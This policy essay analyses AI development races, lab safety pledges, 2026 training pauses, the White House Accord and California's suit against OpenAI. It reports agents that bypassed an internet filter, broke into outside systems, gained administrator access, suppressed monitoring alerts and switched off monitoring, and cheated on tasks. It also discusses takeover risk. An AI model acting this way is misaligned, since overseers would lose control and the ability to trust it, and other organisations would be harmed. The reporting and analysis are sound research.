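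Fudenberg and Koh also assume that hidden systems are harmless until release, but the attack on Hugging Face showed that this isn't always true. If a hidden system were dangerous from the start, a firm that secretly raced would face some of the danger before it earned anything from the system. The firm might then be less tempted to cheat than their calculation suggests, but outsiders would be at risk from a system they didn't know about.

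One proposal is for firms to commit to revealing their internal progress, perhaps through an evaluator such as METR working inside each company. Rivals would then learn about a faster programme before its model reached customers.

Learning sooner that a rival has stopped can also have a drawback. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh model firms that each suspect the other will never stop, whatever happens. If they think this very likely, they race until disaster. If they think it very unlikely, two firms that are willing to stop almost never race forever. With moderate trust, either outcome is possible, and faster detection can at first make an early stop harder to achieve. A firm that will soon hear of its rival's stop loses little by waiting for the rival to go first, but if both wait, neither stops. Even faster detection removes this problem, because a firm that stops first can expect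 its rival to follow almost immediately.

A modest improvement in monitoring might therefore not slow a race as much as some people hope. Better monitoring might still be worth having, but laboratories would also need a way to stop together, so that neither could gain by waiting.

### The prize and the shared danger

Gan rules out this kind of response. Each of the model's three laboratories chooses one share of its computing to spend on making its systems more capable, and keeps to that share throughout. Under a common rule, all three use the share that maximises their combined expected payoff. Safety research takes 5 per cent of computing in every case here:

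| Situation | Share of computing for capability research | Months until AI surpasses human scientists | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three race | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Speed doesn't affect who wins the prize | 0.33% | 55 | 11.8% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 | 5.8% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 | 47% |

The timeline starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering. The risk falls to 4.1 per cent if the laboratories follow a common rule and put 25 per cent of their computing into safety research.

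The common rule comes close to a complete pause in capability research. Smaller cuts cause little delay. If a laboratory halves its research share from 50 to 25 per cent, it finishes after 22.1 months instead of 18, because Gan assumes that halving the computing slows research by only about 30 per cent, and the laboratory's supply of chips keeps growing. A rule with a maximum delay of a year, which governments or companies might find easier to accept, leaves a risk of nearly one in two.

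The laboratories race because each one, acting alone, would need a much larger safety gain to accept a month of delay than the group would. The extra month allows more safety research, which lowers the cumulative hazard, a measure of all the danger ahead. Acting together, the laboratories would accept the delay for a reduction of only 0.0025, enough to make up for receiving their profits later. A laboratory acting alone bears only a third of the danger it creates, so it needs a reduction three times as large, or 0.0075. It needs a further 0.075 to make up for losing some of its chance of winning the commercial prize. The total is about 0.083, or 33 times what the group would accept.

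When the three laboratories are racing, a month's delay by all of them would lower the risk from 75 to about 73 per cent. They would gladly agree to delay together, but none of them gains by delaying alone.

One laboratory's restraint therefore achieves much less than a common rule. If one cuts its research to the common-rule share, the other two reduce theirs from 50 to only 35 per cent. The risk falls to 57 per cent. That drop is large in absolute terms, but it is only about 27 per cent of what the three could achieve together, and the careful laboratory gives its rivals a better chance at the prize.

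In Gan's model, laboratories would also break a voluntary promise to follow the common pace, since each would gain by speeding up again. Firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can sometimes keep such a promise because they expect a rival to retaliate. The difference comes mainly from whether a laboratory can see and respond to what its rivals do. Real laboratories can change their plans, so Gan probably understates what monitoring could achieve, but they can't do so as quickly as Fudenberg and Koh's firms, which respond without delay.

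All of Gan's results depend on assumed inputs. The 75 per cent risk and the 18 months come from AI Futures Project, as does the judgement that an approval system based on safety evidence could cut the risk to 40 per cent. Gan used that judgement to estimate how much safety research achieves. If the risk from racing is 25 per cent instead of 75, the common rule lowers it to 3.8 per cent, so the rule prevents 21 percentage points of risk instead of 69.

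The value of delay depends even more on whether people learn how to make AI safer in the meantime. If they learned nothing, going slowly would only leave the world exposed to each dangerous system for longer. Gan finds that in that case neither laboratories racing each other nor a group following a common rule would slow down.

### What instant publication would change

In Gan's model, publishing every discovery immediately would slow the laboratories to the same pace as a common rule would. Each laboratory could use everything the others had found as soon as they found it, so none could get ahead. Extra research would make the final system arrive sooner for everyone without improving any laboratory's chance of winning the prize.

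Publication would also make each laboratory take full account of the danger. If three laboratories share their discoveries, extra research by one moves all three forward. One laboratory's effects on everyone's timing and on the shared danger are smaller than the whole group's by the same proportion, so the laboratory weighs the two as the group would. Removing only the contest for the prize does less, because two thirds of the danger each laboratory creates still falls on the others.

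Openness would have to go much further than ordinary scientific publishing to end the contest between laboratories. Google DeepMind reportedly waits six months to publish some papers, which would let it use a discovery before anyone else and bring back part of the contest. A laboratory could also publish most of its work and keep the best ideas for itself. So either laboratories would have to lose their reasons for withholding research, or someone would have to find and punish secret projects.

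The model also leaves out how laboratories would pay for their work. In the model, the prize stays the same size after publication and each laboratory keeps a one-in-three chance of winning it. In practice, investors might give much less money to a company that hands every discovery to its competitors. That could slow development further or shift the money to laboratories that refuse to publish.

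### Who else would learn from openness

Gan does not mention that published discoveries would also reach foreign rivals. A laboratory outside the arrangement could combine everyone's published work with its own secret improvements and take the lead. The publishing laboratories would then have a reason to race again.

Smaller and less careful developers could benefit from openness too. A new training method is of limited use to someone without enough chips to train a frontier model, but Bergal worried that publishing a method that greatly reduces the number of chips needed could let many more people try to build AGI. A method for removing a model's safeguards would be dangerous even in the hands of people who could never train the model themselves.

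Once a genetic sequence or an AI training method is public, nobody can take it back if it turns out to be more dangerous than expected. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe how researchers posted the genetic sequences of Ebola, influenza and other deadly pathogens online, which later raised fears that terrorists would use them. They note that a state could ban most publication and still continue biological research, though more slowly.

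The kind of pacing Fudenberg and Koh describe needs far less openness than Gan's ideal. Rivals must learn promptly how far each firm has progressed, but they don't need its methods, code or model weights. An evaluator with access to a laboratory could confirm that its most capable internal system is within an agreed limit and keep everything else confidential. The evaluator would have to check this independently, because a laboratory could falsely claim to have slowed down, much as Khrushchev claimed missiles he didn't have.

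Even this limited disclosure would tell laboratories how close their rivals are, and close races are the most dangerous in Armstrong's model. If pacing succeeds, the firms stay level at the safety threshold and each knows the other's position. If the arrangement then collapsed, they would begin a new race with almost no lead between them, and in Armstrong's model the leader of such a race takes almost no precautions.

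## What the companies have done about safety under competition

Armstrong's model predicts the fewest precautions when the leading laboratories are almost level, and by late 2026 they were close to that. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that the leading American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. Their safety record only partly fits the prediction. Several weakened promises because of what rivals might do, but some of the same companies later stopped training or held back models while a competitor carried on.

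### What outsiders can measure

No frontier laboratory seems to publish an audited figure for its safety spending. Such a figure would be hard to define, since training a model to follow instructions makes it both safer and easier to sell. In Gan's model, laboratories spend 5 per cent of their computing on safety, but that figure is an assumption.

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team to work out how people could control AI more capable than themselves, and pledged it 20 per cent of the computing power the company had secured by then, over four years. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing unnamed sources, that the team never received close to that much and that managers repeatedly turned down its requests. The team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left that month, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that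 the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power.

The pledge was also smaller than it sounded, because it covered only a fifth of the computing capacity OpenAI had in 2023. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, wrote in January 2026 that this capacity had grown from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to about 1.9 in 2025. A fifth of the 2023 figure is 0.04 gigawatts, or about 2 per cent of the 2025 figure. Leike's account suggests that the team lost out to commercial products, as the old argument implies, but managers may also have doubted that its research was worth the computing capacity.

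Staff numbers are a little more informative. In November 2026 Anthropic was moving more than 100 employees to work on alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, after earlier moving dozens, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. A hundred people are about 2 per cent of Anthropic's staff, though a larger share of its engineers. These moves show that safety work grew, but not how large it was before. Some of that work also protects Anthropic's profits, so the company would have good reason to do it even if it cared nothing for public safety. For example, it built restricted computing clusters to prevent theft of its model weights, and it plans to use similar ones to protect its research secrets.

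The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the widest comparison of companies. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against large-scale risks, collected evidence on 37 indicators from public documents and a survey of the companies. Seven experts then graded each company in six areas, deciding for themselves how much weight to give each indicator. Overall scores run from 0 (F) to 4 (A). One area, "existential safety", covers a company's plans for keeping control of AI that is at least as capable as people.

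| Company | Winter 2025 grade | Summer 2026 grade | Summer 2026 score | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 | D+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 | D |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 | F |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | D | D- | 0.88 | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | 0.87 | F |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 | F |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | not graded | F | 0.33 | F |

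The three companies with the best safety grades are also among the strongest commercially, which is some evidence against the idea that the market simply punishes caution. Perhaps their money pays for both better models and more safety work, or large business customers demand safety work. The pattern also fits the version of Armstrong's model in which teams know only their own capability and the least capable teams take the most risk.

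The grades mostly reflect what companies have written down and disclosed. According to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*, Mistral, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek ignored the survey, and Mistral, which ranked last, responded that the framework doesn't suit a developer of open models. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, before the attack on Hugging Face and the pauses that followed.

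Tests of how models behave can give a different ranking. Gray Swan, a safety start-up, measured how often AI agents cheat to get a good score without doing the task. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives a rate of 0.8 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1 per cent for two Anthropic models, 50.9 per cent for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Yet newer Google models did best at resisting malicious instructions hidden in text they read. So a company can handle one fault well but neglect another, which a single grade does not show. Gray Swan says it pays for these public tests itself and controls the findings. However, its co-founder Zico Kolter joined OpenAI's board in 2024, so it would be good for someone else to confirm OpenAI's first place.

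### Promises that depend on rivals

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers only days to examine its newest models, down from months. The newspaper's sources blamed pressure to release quickly and stay ahead of competitors. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that some of its dangerous capabilities were discovered only after two months. OpenAI said that automated tests had made the process more efficient and that it still tested thoroughly for catastrophic risks.

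Both accounts could be true. Automated tests can put thousands of questions to a model overnight, but they may miss a danger that nobody has thought to test for. The trend was also uneven, since METR had access to GPT-5 for four weeks before its release that August.

Four days after the newspaper's report, OpenAI updated its Preparedness Framework, the policy that determines which safeguards a dangerous model needs. The new version allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

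A reasonable argument for the clause is that blocking help with a cyberattack in ChatGPT prevents less harm if anyone can already get the same help from a rival's model. But a second unguarded model still gives attackers another option, perhaps a better one. The clause also lets the least careful developer affect the safeguards of a more careful one, which is how all developers in Polborn's model end up with the same loose restrictions.

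Anthropic made a larger change. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, committed it to pause training more powerful models if it didn't have adequate safeguards ready. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic also argued that if careful developers stopped, those with the weakest protections would set the pace.

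The new condition fits Fudenberg and Koh's model, in which a firm facing a rival determined to race can improve safety by slowing down only if it is ahead. So Anthropic's reasoning is sound if its rivals won't respond. But every laboratory can make the same argument. If three laboratories are level and each will pause only when it is well ahead, none of them will pause. Anthropic also judges for itself whether its lead is significant.

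The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or withdrawn promises to pause, some of them citing competitors. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concludes that the voluntary system began to erode before governments had replaced it. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist on the index's panel, went further, saying companies now plan to release systems even when they are demonstrably unsafe. The written policies don't go that far; OpenAI's clause, for example, still requires safeguards. But a promise that a company may revise when a rival is less cautious offers the least assurance in a close race, when people would most want to rely on it.

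### What they stopped in 2026

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that its unreleased GPT-6 Astra had reached the "critical" level of cyber capability, the highest in its framework. It paused any internal work on the model that didn't meet stricter controls, according to Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). On 18 August it announced that it had also paused for two weeks some of the reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that prepares models for customers. It held back its largest planned run until 28 August, according to *Path to Astra* (2026), and began releasing Astra to selected customers on 3 September.

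A second pause came within weeks. On 20 September an agent in a training run bypassed a filter on internet access and questioned an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run, and by 25 September it had said it would pause all other training, evaluation and use with tools for its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). Three days later, news broke that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests the model hadn't reliably stayed within what its users had authorised, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

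The delay was short. The blogger Zvi noted in *AI #195* that OpenAI had released two newer models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, by 19 November. Customers therefore got a successor three to seven weeks after they would have had GPT-6.1. The low cheating rate that Gray Swan measured suggests that OpenAI may have used the time to fix something, though cheating on a test and exceeding one's authority are different faults. The delay may also have reduced its sales, since OpenAI's revenue didn't grow in October or November, but competition from Anthropic could explain that just as well.

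On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations' systems during badly configured tests. It then halted external cyber evaluations and, for several weeks, paused training in its riskier reinforcement learning environments, according to its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the initial training of its next frontier model from November to January, at least six weeks later than planned. He said that no incident, or credible worry about one, had prompted the delay, and that Anthropic would wait longer if its security and alignment work fell short. IANS's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work* adds that the company postponed the general release of some advanced models and limited its own staff's use of one, but continued with smaller research projects.

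Six weeks would be half of a three-month lead, so the delay could matter competitively. Anthropic still had a new product, Claude Fable 5.2, which it had announced on 9 November. It is too early to know how much the delay will hurt Anthropic's competitive position, because in early December it still had weeks to go, and a company can make up some of the lost time by preparing better data and experiments while it waits. Anthropic announced the delay eleven days after its shares began trading, so the announcement couldn't have affected demand in the share sale.

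Meta delayed a model in its Muse series, citing safety and security, but its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, implied that the industry as a whole needn't slow down (ETV Bharat, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, 2026). A late model hurts Meta less than it would hurt OpenAI or Anthropic, because advertising pays for Meta's research.

Google moved fastest in these months. It released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) from Freedom Bunker, a site hostile to Amodei's proposals. Its rivals' restraint doesn't seem to have slowed it, whereas Gan's model would have predicted at least a partial slowdown. However, the number of releases is a poor measure of how much computing a company puts into research. Google may also have had no comparable incident to deal with, and frequent releases don't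 prove that it tested the models badly.

### Why they stopped

Incidents best explain the timing of OpenAI's pauses, since both came within weeks of an agent getting out of a supposedly closed environment. Even a company that cared only about itself might pause after such an incident, because agents it can't contain put its own code, secrets and customer data at risk. California alleges that OpenAI's agents gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside the company, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). Self-interest gives a company a strong reason to fix that problem, but much less reason to prevent a rare disaster that would mostly hurt others.

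The law probably played a smaller and less visible part. Bonta, California's attorney general, served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena only in October, after both pauses had begun. But SB 53, which requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, was already in force. Once OpenAI suspected that Astra had reached the "critical" level in its framework, ignoring that framework could have broken the law. This kind of law can also encourage companies to weaken their frameworks, because it penalises them for breaking a framework but not for writing a weaker one.

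Reputation affects hiring as well as sales. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei says he asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic. After a few have done so, he writes, other companies almost always become more interested in that practice. He calls the result a "race to the top". But Zvi points out in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that a candidate who wants to please a new employer may exaggerate how much the practice mattered. The weakened pause pledges also suggest that companies can copy weaker safety practices as easily as stronger ones. Amodei concedes that the strategy works best for a company in the lead, and that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field.

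Conviction is hardest to observe, and Anthropic's January delay is the best evidence for it. No incident forced the company to act, and it seems to have had something to lose. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic had also held back the first version of Claude for roughly six months because it was unsure of the model's safety. OpenAI launched ChatGPT during that time, in November 2022. Holding Claude back delayed one early chatbot but didn't prevent the commercial race, and it let a rival win the first hundred million users.

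### The letter, the essay and the Accord

By the summer of 2026, the companies had begun to discuss a collective slowdown. In June Anthropic said it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or briefly pausing AI development, while OpenAI argued that democratic governments must settle the rules, not companies acting alone (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). An open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, then asked for government support for an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace automated AI development. This was a modest request, since the tools would only make a slowdown possible. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as influencing when developers in a given country, or worldwide, build AI above a stated level of capability.

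Amodei went further on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which gives two reasons why he changed his mind about speed. First, AI systems had begun to accelerate the development of their successors, so safety research might not keep up. Second, the Hugging Face attack made him worry that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents that behaved as badly could take over the entire internet. That forecast is his judgement, and he offers no calculation for it.

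He also says he thought a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models of that time couldn't deceive people or act on their own well enough for researchers to learn much by studying them. Today's models can, so he believes an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the danger. Gan's case for delay depends on the same assumption.

Amodei proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier laboratory gives outside evaluators access like an employee's, so that they can check its promises.
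2. Laboratories in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on speed, with government help where competition law might forbid such agreements.
3. Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, so far as each side can verify it.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step, and OpenAI followed. Both have since let evaluators in, but with less access than employees have, partly to protect their intellectual property, according to Zvi. This secrecy directly weakens a safety measure, because an evaluator who can't see the newest training method may be unable to tell whether it is dangerous or whether the laboratory has sped up.

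OpenAI has also suggested a way to measure how fast AI is improving. Zvi reports in *AI #197* that the company published the "perplexity" of its base models over time. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of a text, so it falls as models improve. A rule could limit how quickly it falls, but a limit on perplexity alone would miss the large gains that laboratories make after training the base model, through reinforcement learning and better tools.

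On 29 September Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The Accord is voluntary and, as Gan points out, sets no penalties and no limit on speed. No Chinese developer signed it.

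The Accord may still be useful because auditors could confirm to each company that its rivals run the tests they claim to run, which would remove one excuse for skipping its own. But it can't resolve Kaplan's objection, because a signatory that decided to wait six weeks would have no assurance that any of the others would wait too.

In his second essay, Amodei asked for a law instead. It would require companies to assess a powerful model's risks before training it, using it internally, or selling it. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the models, and regulators could block those they judged too dangerous. The law would also require companies to have embedded evaluators and to meet safety thresholds before they went further, and it would restrict the use of new models to build their successors.

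Anthropic, acting alone, is trying a 14-day wait before it uses a newly trained, more capable model to help develop the next one. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days and let an agency extend it. A company will apparently accept four to six times as much delay if its competitors have to accept it too, which is close to what the racing models predict. But Anthropic may also have started with a short wait because it was still working out how to run one.

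A binding AI law looks possible but hard to pass. Wiblin reports in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that Democrats won at least 250 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate in November's elections. President Trump opposes pacing and binding regulation, and overriding his veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. Even if every Democrat agreed, the bill would need 40 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Wiblin thinks smaller measures, such as whistleblower protection and mandatory incident reporting, have a better chance. He cites polling in which four in five Americans wanted to keep safety rules even if they slowed AI down.

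Some critics consider the proposal too weak. Representative Greg Casar wants to ban "superintelligent" AI permanently and has a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to do so, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Amodei rejects a ban because he thinks authoritarian states would build the technology first, expects great benefits from it, and believes companies can build it safely. Zvi complains that Amodei hardly argues for the last of these reasons. Amodei's case depends heavily on it, since an agreement that included China would answer the first objection but would not make an unsafe system safer.

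### Whether pacing would protect the leaders

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial pressure can produce a race to the bottom. But he objects to Amodei as the one calling for a slower race, because Anthropic was winning it and was about to sell shares on the strength of a claimed $30 trillion market. Karpf concludes that the industry shouldn't police itself. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, draws the opposite conclusion. He thinks that companies with many lawyers would write the rules and shut out everyone else, and that nobody has explained how to restrain the regulator. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic is a reason to take the worry about regulators seriously.

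Whether pacing would help the leaders depends on the rule, because rules with large fixed costs favour big companies. If testing and audits cost every developer a hypothetical $20 million a year, that would equal less than three hours of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, but 40 per cent of the annual revenue of a start-up with $50 million in sales.

If only models that advance the frontier have to wait 60 days, the leader is delayed while its followers get closer. But if every laboratory has to wait before surpassing its own best model, they all keep their places. Amodei hopes that coordinated pacing would let companies spend time on safety without losing their commercial advantage. A competitor that is behind could fairly read that as a promise to preserve the current ranking.

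Amodei replies that the laws Anthropic has supported, SB 53 and the RAISE Act, exempt small firms by setting a revenue threshold of $500 million. According to the legal publication Lawfare, start-ups dispute that this frees them from the burden. For example, a large customer might demand the same paperwork from every supplier, including those the law exempts. The critics are right that Anthropic could gain from some versions of its own proposal, which is a reason to look closely at thresholds and exemptions. But we can't judge whether the danger is real from a company's interest in a rule.

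### California's case against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI over how it develops and tests models. Rob Bonta, the attorney general, called the attack on Hugging Face "the predictable result" of a culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI* (2026). This is the fourth link of the old argument, made as a legal accusation. California sued even though it benefits financially from the industry. AI companies had attracted $366 billion of venture capital to the state in 2026, about half of it connected to OpenAI and Anthropic, and this had helped turn a budget deficit into a surplus.

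The state alleges under its unfair competition law that OpenAI misled people about the safety of its work and let agents enter other organisations' systems without permission. It also alleges that the testing was a public nuisance, meaning something that harms or endangers a community. Both claims rest on general laws that long predate frontier models, so Bonta doesn't have to show that the attack meets SB 53's narrow definition of a critical incident.

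He wants the court to order OpenAI to change how it works and give up any unlawful profits, and to impose civil penalties of $2,500 per violation on each defendant. According to the complaint, OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If the court counted 80 cases as one violation each for both named defendants, the penalties would total $400,000, about what OpenAI earned every five minutes in the third quarter. A court could also count violations differently and reach a far larger sum. Even so, an order to change its testing would probably affect OpenAI more than the penalties.

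OpenAI says California's suit singles it out for a problem that every major laboratory has found. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), the company points to its stronger safeguards and to the technical and independent reports it published after the attack. Broadband Breakfast reported that in October OpenAI had told California's governor it supported mandatory shutdown controls and yearly independent audits. Anthropic's own break-ins make the complaint fairly plausible, but they don't show that OpenAI's precautions were adequate, because other laboratories could have been careless in the same way.

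The case could make laboratories test more carefully, since a court order would hurt them more than another week of testing in a secure environment. It could also make them disclose less, because much of the state's evidence comes from OpenAI's own disclosures, including an October report that agents inside the company had suppressed monitoring alerts and switched off monitoring. A rival's lawyers may decide it is safer not to publish such findings, or not to look for them. Courts and legislators can reduce that temptation by making the reports compulsory for every laboratory and by treating concealment more harshly than an honest report of failure. No court has yet ruled on California's claims.

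## Whether a different kind of laboratory would be safer

California blames the attack on Hugging Face on a company that put growth ahead of safety. If a company's need for growth is the problem, a laboratory with different owners might be safer. A government could run one project for the whole country, or several countries could share a laboratory. A company could also give people with no financial stake the power to overrule its investors. These arrangements differ in several ways that matter for safety:

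| | Single government project | International laboratory | Company with a special structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racers left | One at home, plus foreign rivals | Fewer if it replaces companies, one more if it doesn't | As many as before |
| Who can see inside | Officials with clearance | Member states | Directors, trustees and any auditors |
| Who can stop the work | The president, or Congress by cutting funds | A vote of the members | The board |
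| Who gains power | The government of the day | The members with the most votes or data centres | Founders, directors and investors |
| Who pays | Taxpayers of one country | Taxpayers of several | Investors and customers |

### A single government project

In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. It suggested long government contracts for leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. The companies would therefore still have done much of the work, while the government chose the goal and paid for it.

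Other proposals would go further and merge the American laboratories. A merged laboratory would have no domestic rival, so it would have less reason to skip tests. It could keep its model weights in government buildings, and it would have the combined chips of the laboratories that merged. If Gan's assumption about how computing affects research speed is right, three equal laboratories that merged could do a year's research in about seven months and use the time saved for safety work.

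*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) is a rough note on merging Western developers into one project, published by Forethought, a group that studies the consequences of advanced AI. Forethought's researchers expect a merger to reduce racing within the West, though perhaps not by much, because regulation could also slow separate companies. A merger would also remove companies' reasons to examine each other's models and publish safety research. The effect on China is harder to predict. A bigger American lead would leave more time to pause, but China might merge its own developers in response and try harder to steal the project's model. Stopping might also be politically impossible for a project that existed to beat China.

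Forethought's main worry is that a merger into one project would concentrate power. No other Western company would have both the skill and the incentive to expose misconduct. A few insiders might secretly train the model to obey them and use it to seize control of the government. The project could promise to sell access widely and accept oversight, but a monopoly can drop such promises more easily than a company that would lose customers to a rival. Forethought leans against a merger for this reason, though it says the answer is very uncertain.

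Forethought judged several projects safer partly because it thought governments could feasibly control the race between Western companies. That now looks less likely. Two years later, the companies have signed an accord that doesn't limit how fast they develop AI, and President Trump opposes binding rules. Forethought's worry about power has held up better. When Hegseth demanded Claude without restrictions, Amodei could refuse and go to court, whereas the head of a government laboratory would have had to obey or resign.

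A government project would probably also be secret. Harry Truman learned what the Manhattan Project was building only after he became president. An employee who objects to classified work can resign but usually can't warn the public. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project in late 1944, when he heard that Germany had given up on a bomb, and security officials told him not to discuss his reasons.

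Supporters of nationalisation worry about private power. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs shouldn't control. Adam Thierer disagrees in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), arguing that every major technological revolution brings calls for political control. War on the Rocks' *The Manhattan Project Mindset* compares the heads of AI companies, who can decide alone to release a powerful model, with the president, who can decide alone to launch nuclear weapons. Nationalisation wouldn't necessarily stop one person from deciding alone, because the president might then make both decisions.

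### Why a national project might provoke an attack

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept for the sake of argument what most advocates of a national race believe. They assume that the first state with superintelligence, AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks, could defeat any rival, and that governments know this and act rationally to survive. China would then see an American project as a threat to its existence, and might hack or bomb the data centres before the project succeeded. The United States could avoid that risk only if China didn't understand the stakes, didn't know about the project, or thought it could win the race itself. A project that needs gigawatts of electricity would be very hard to hide.

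Winning the race would also be dangerous, because an AI able to defeat China's armed forces could overpower the United States if its makers lost control of it. If they kept control, they would have more power than Congress or the courts could check. Katzke and Futerman conclude that each state would prefer that nobody raced, and would race only because it expected its rival to. They call this a trust dilemma, as opposed to a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is the better choice whatever the rival does.

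Suppose a state gets a score of 4 if neither side races, 3 if it races alone, 2 if both race, and 0 if only its rival races. Let *p* be the chance that the rival holds back. Restraint is worth 4*p*, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Restraint is better if *p* is above two thirds, so inspections that made each side more confident that the other would hold back could prevent the race. But if racing alone were worth 5 instead of 3, racing would be better at any value of *p*, and inspections alone wouldn't prevent it.

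The argument therefore depends on leaders believing that even winning the race would probably go badly. A president who trusted the project's safety team might well prefer racing alone. Katzke and Futerman also expect inspectors to distinguish a superintelligence project from civilian AI. That looks doubtful, since OpenAI and Anthropic sell models to the public and use the same kinds of chips to develop more powerful ones.

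### What the US government has set up

The Genesis Mission, which President Trump compared to the Manhattan Project when he launched it in November 2025, is a programme to apply AI to scientific research, not to build AGI. His order, published as *Launching the Genesis Mission* (White House, 2025), requires the Energy Department to bring government supercomputers and scientific data together on one platform. Researchers are to use it to train models for particular sciences and to build AI agents that test hypotheses. The first year's awards covered 297 projects, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026).

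Genesis's budget is also far too small for a frontier race. About 15 agencies have committed more than $5 billion, and companies have promised $2.5 billion in computing, access to models and other help, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. Anthropic spends more than that on computing in a quarter. Both houses of Congress rejected a White House request for $1.2 billion for the Energy Department's AI and quantum office, and a Senate committee proposed at most about $468 million for Genesis work. The frontier companies help supply Genesis, so it doesn't compete with them.

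Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force of officials, on 4 October 2026. He prefers to call all AI "super intelligence", so the name doesn't mean that the group is trying to build a superintelligence. Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* explains that it will not work as a research laboratory. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. The other leaders include Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who negotiated with Anthropic, and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission. The group will review AI risks and how companies report incidents, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*, and has until about the beginning of February 2027 to present its findings.

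When Trump announced the group, he gave it no stated authority over companies and no role in enforcing the White House Accord, as El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?* points out. The group could still lead to regulation. Two weeks later, Clayton said that developers are responsible if their agents break into websites and that the group was considering mandatory incident reports, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026).

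### Whether there is a race with China

Advocates of a national project usually say that China will win if the United States slows down. After ChatGPT's release, the idea spread in Washington that AGI would come soon and suddenly, and that whoever built it first would dominate permanently. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how officials then tried to slow China by restricting its access to chips.

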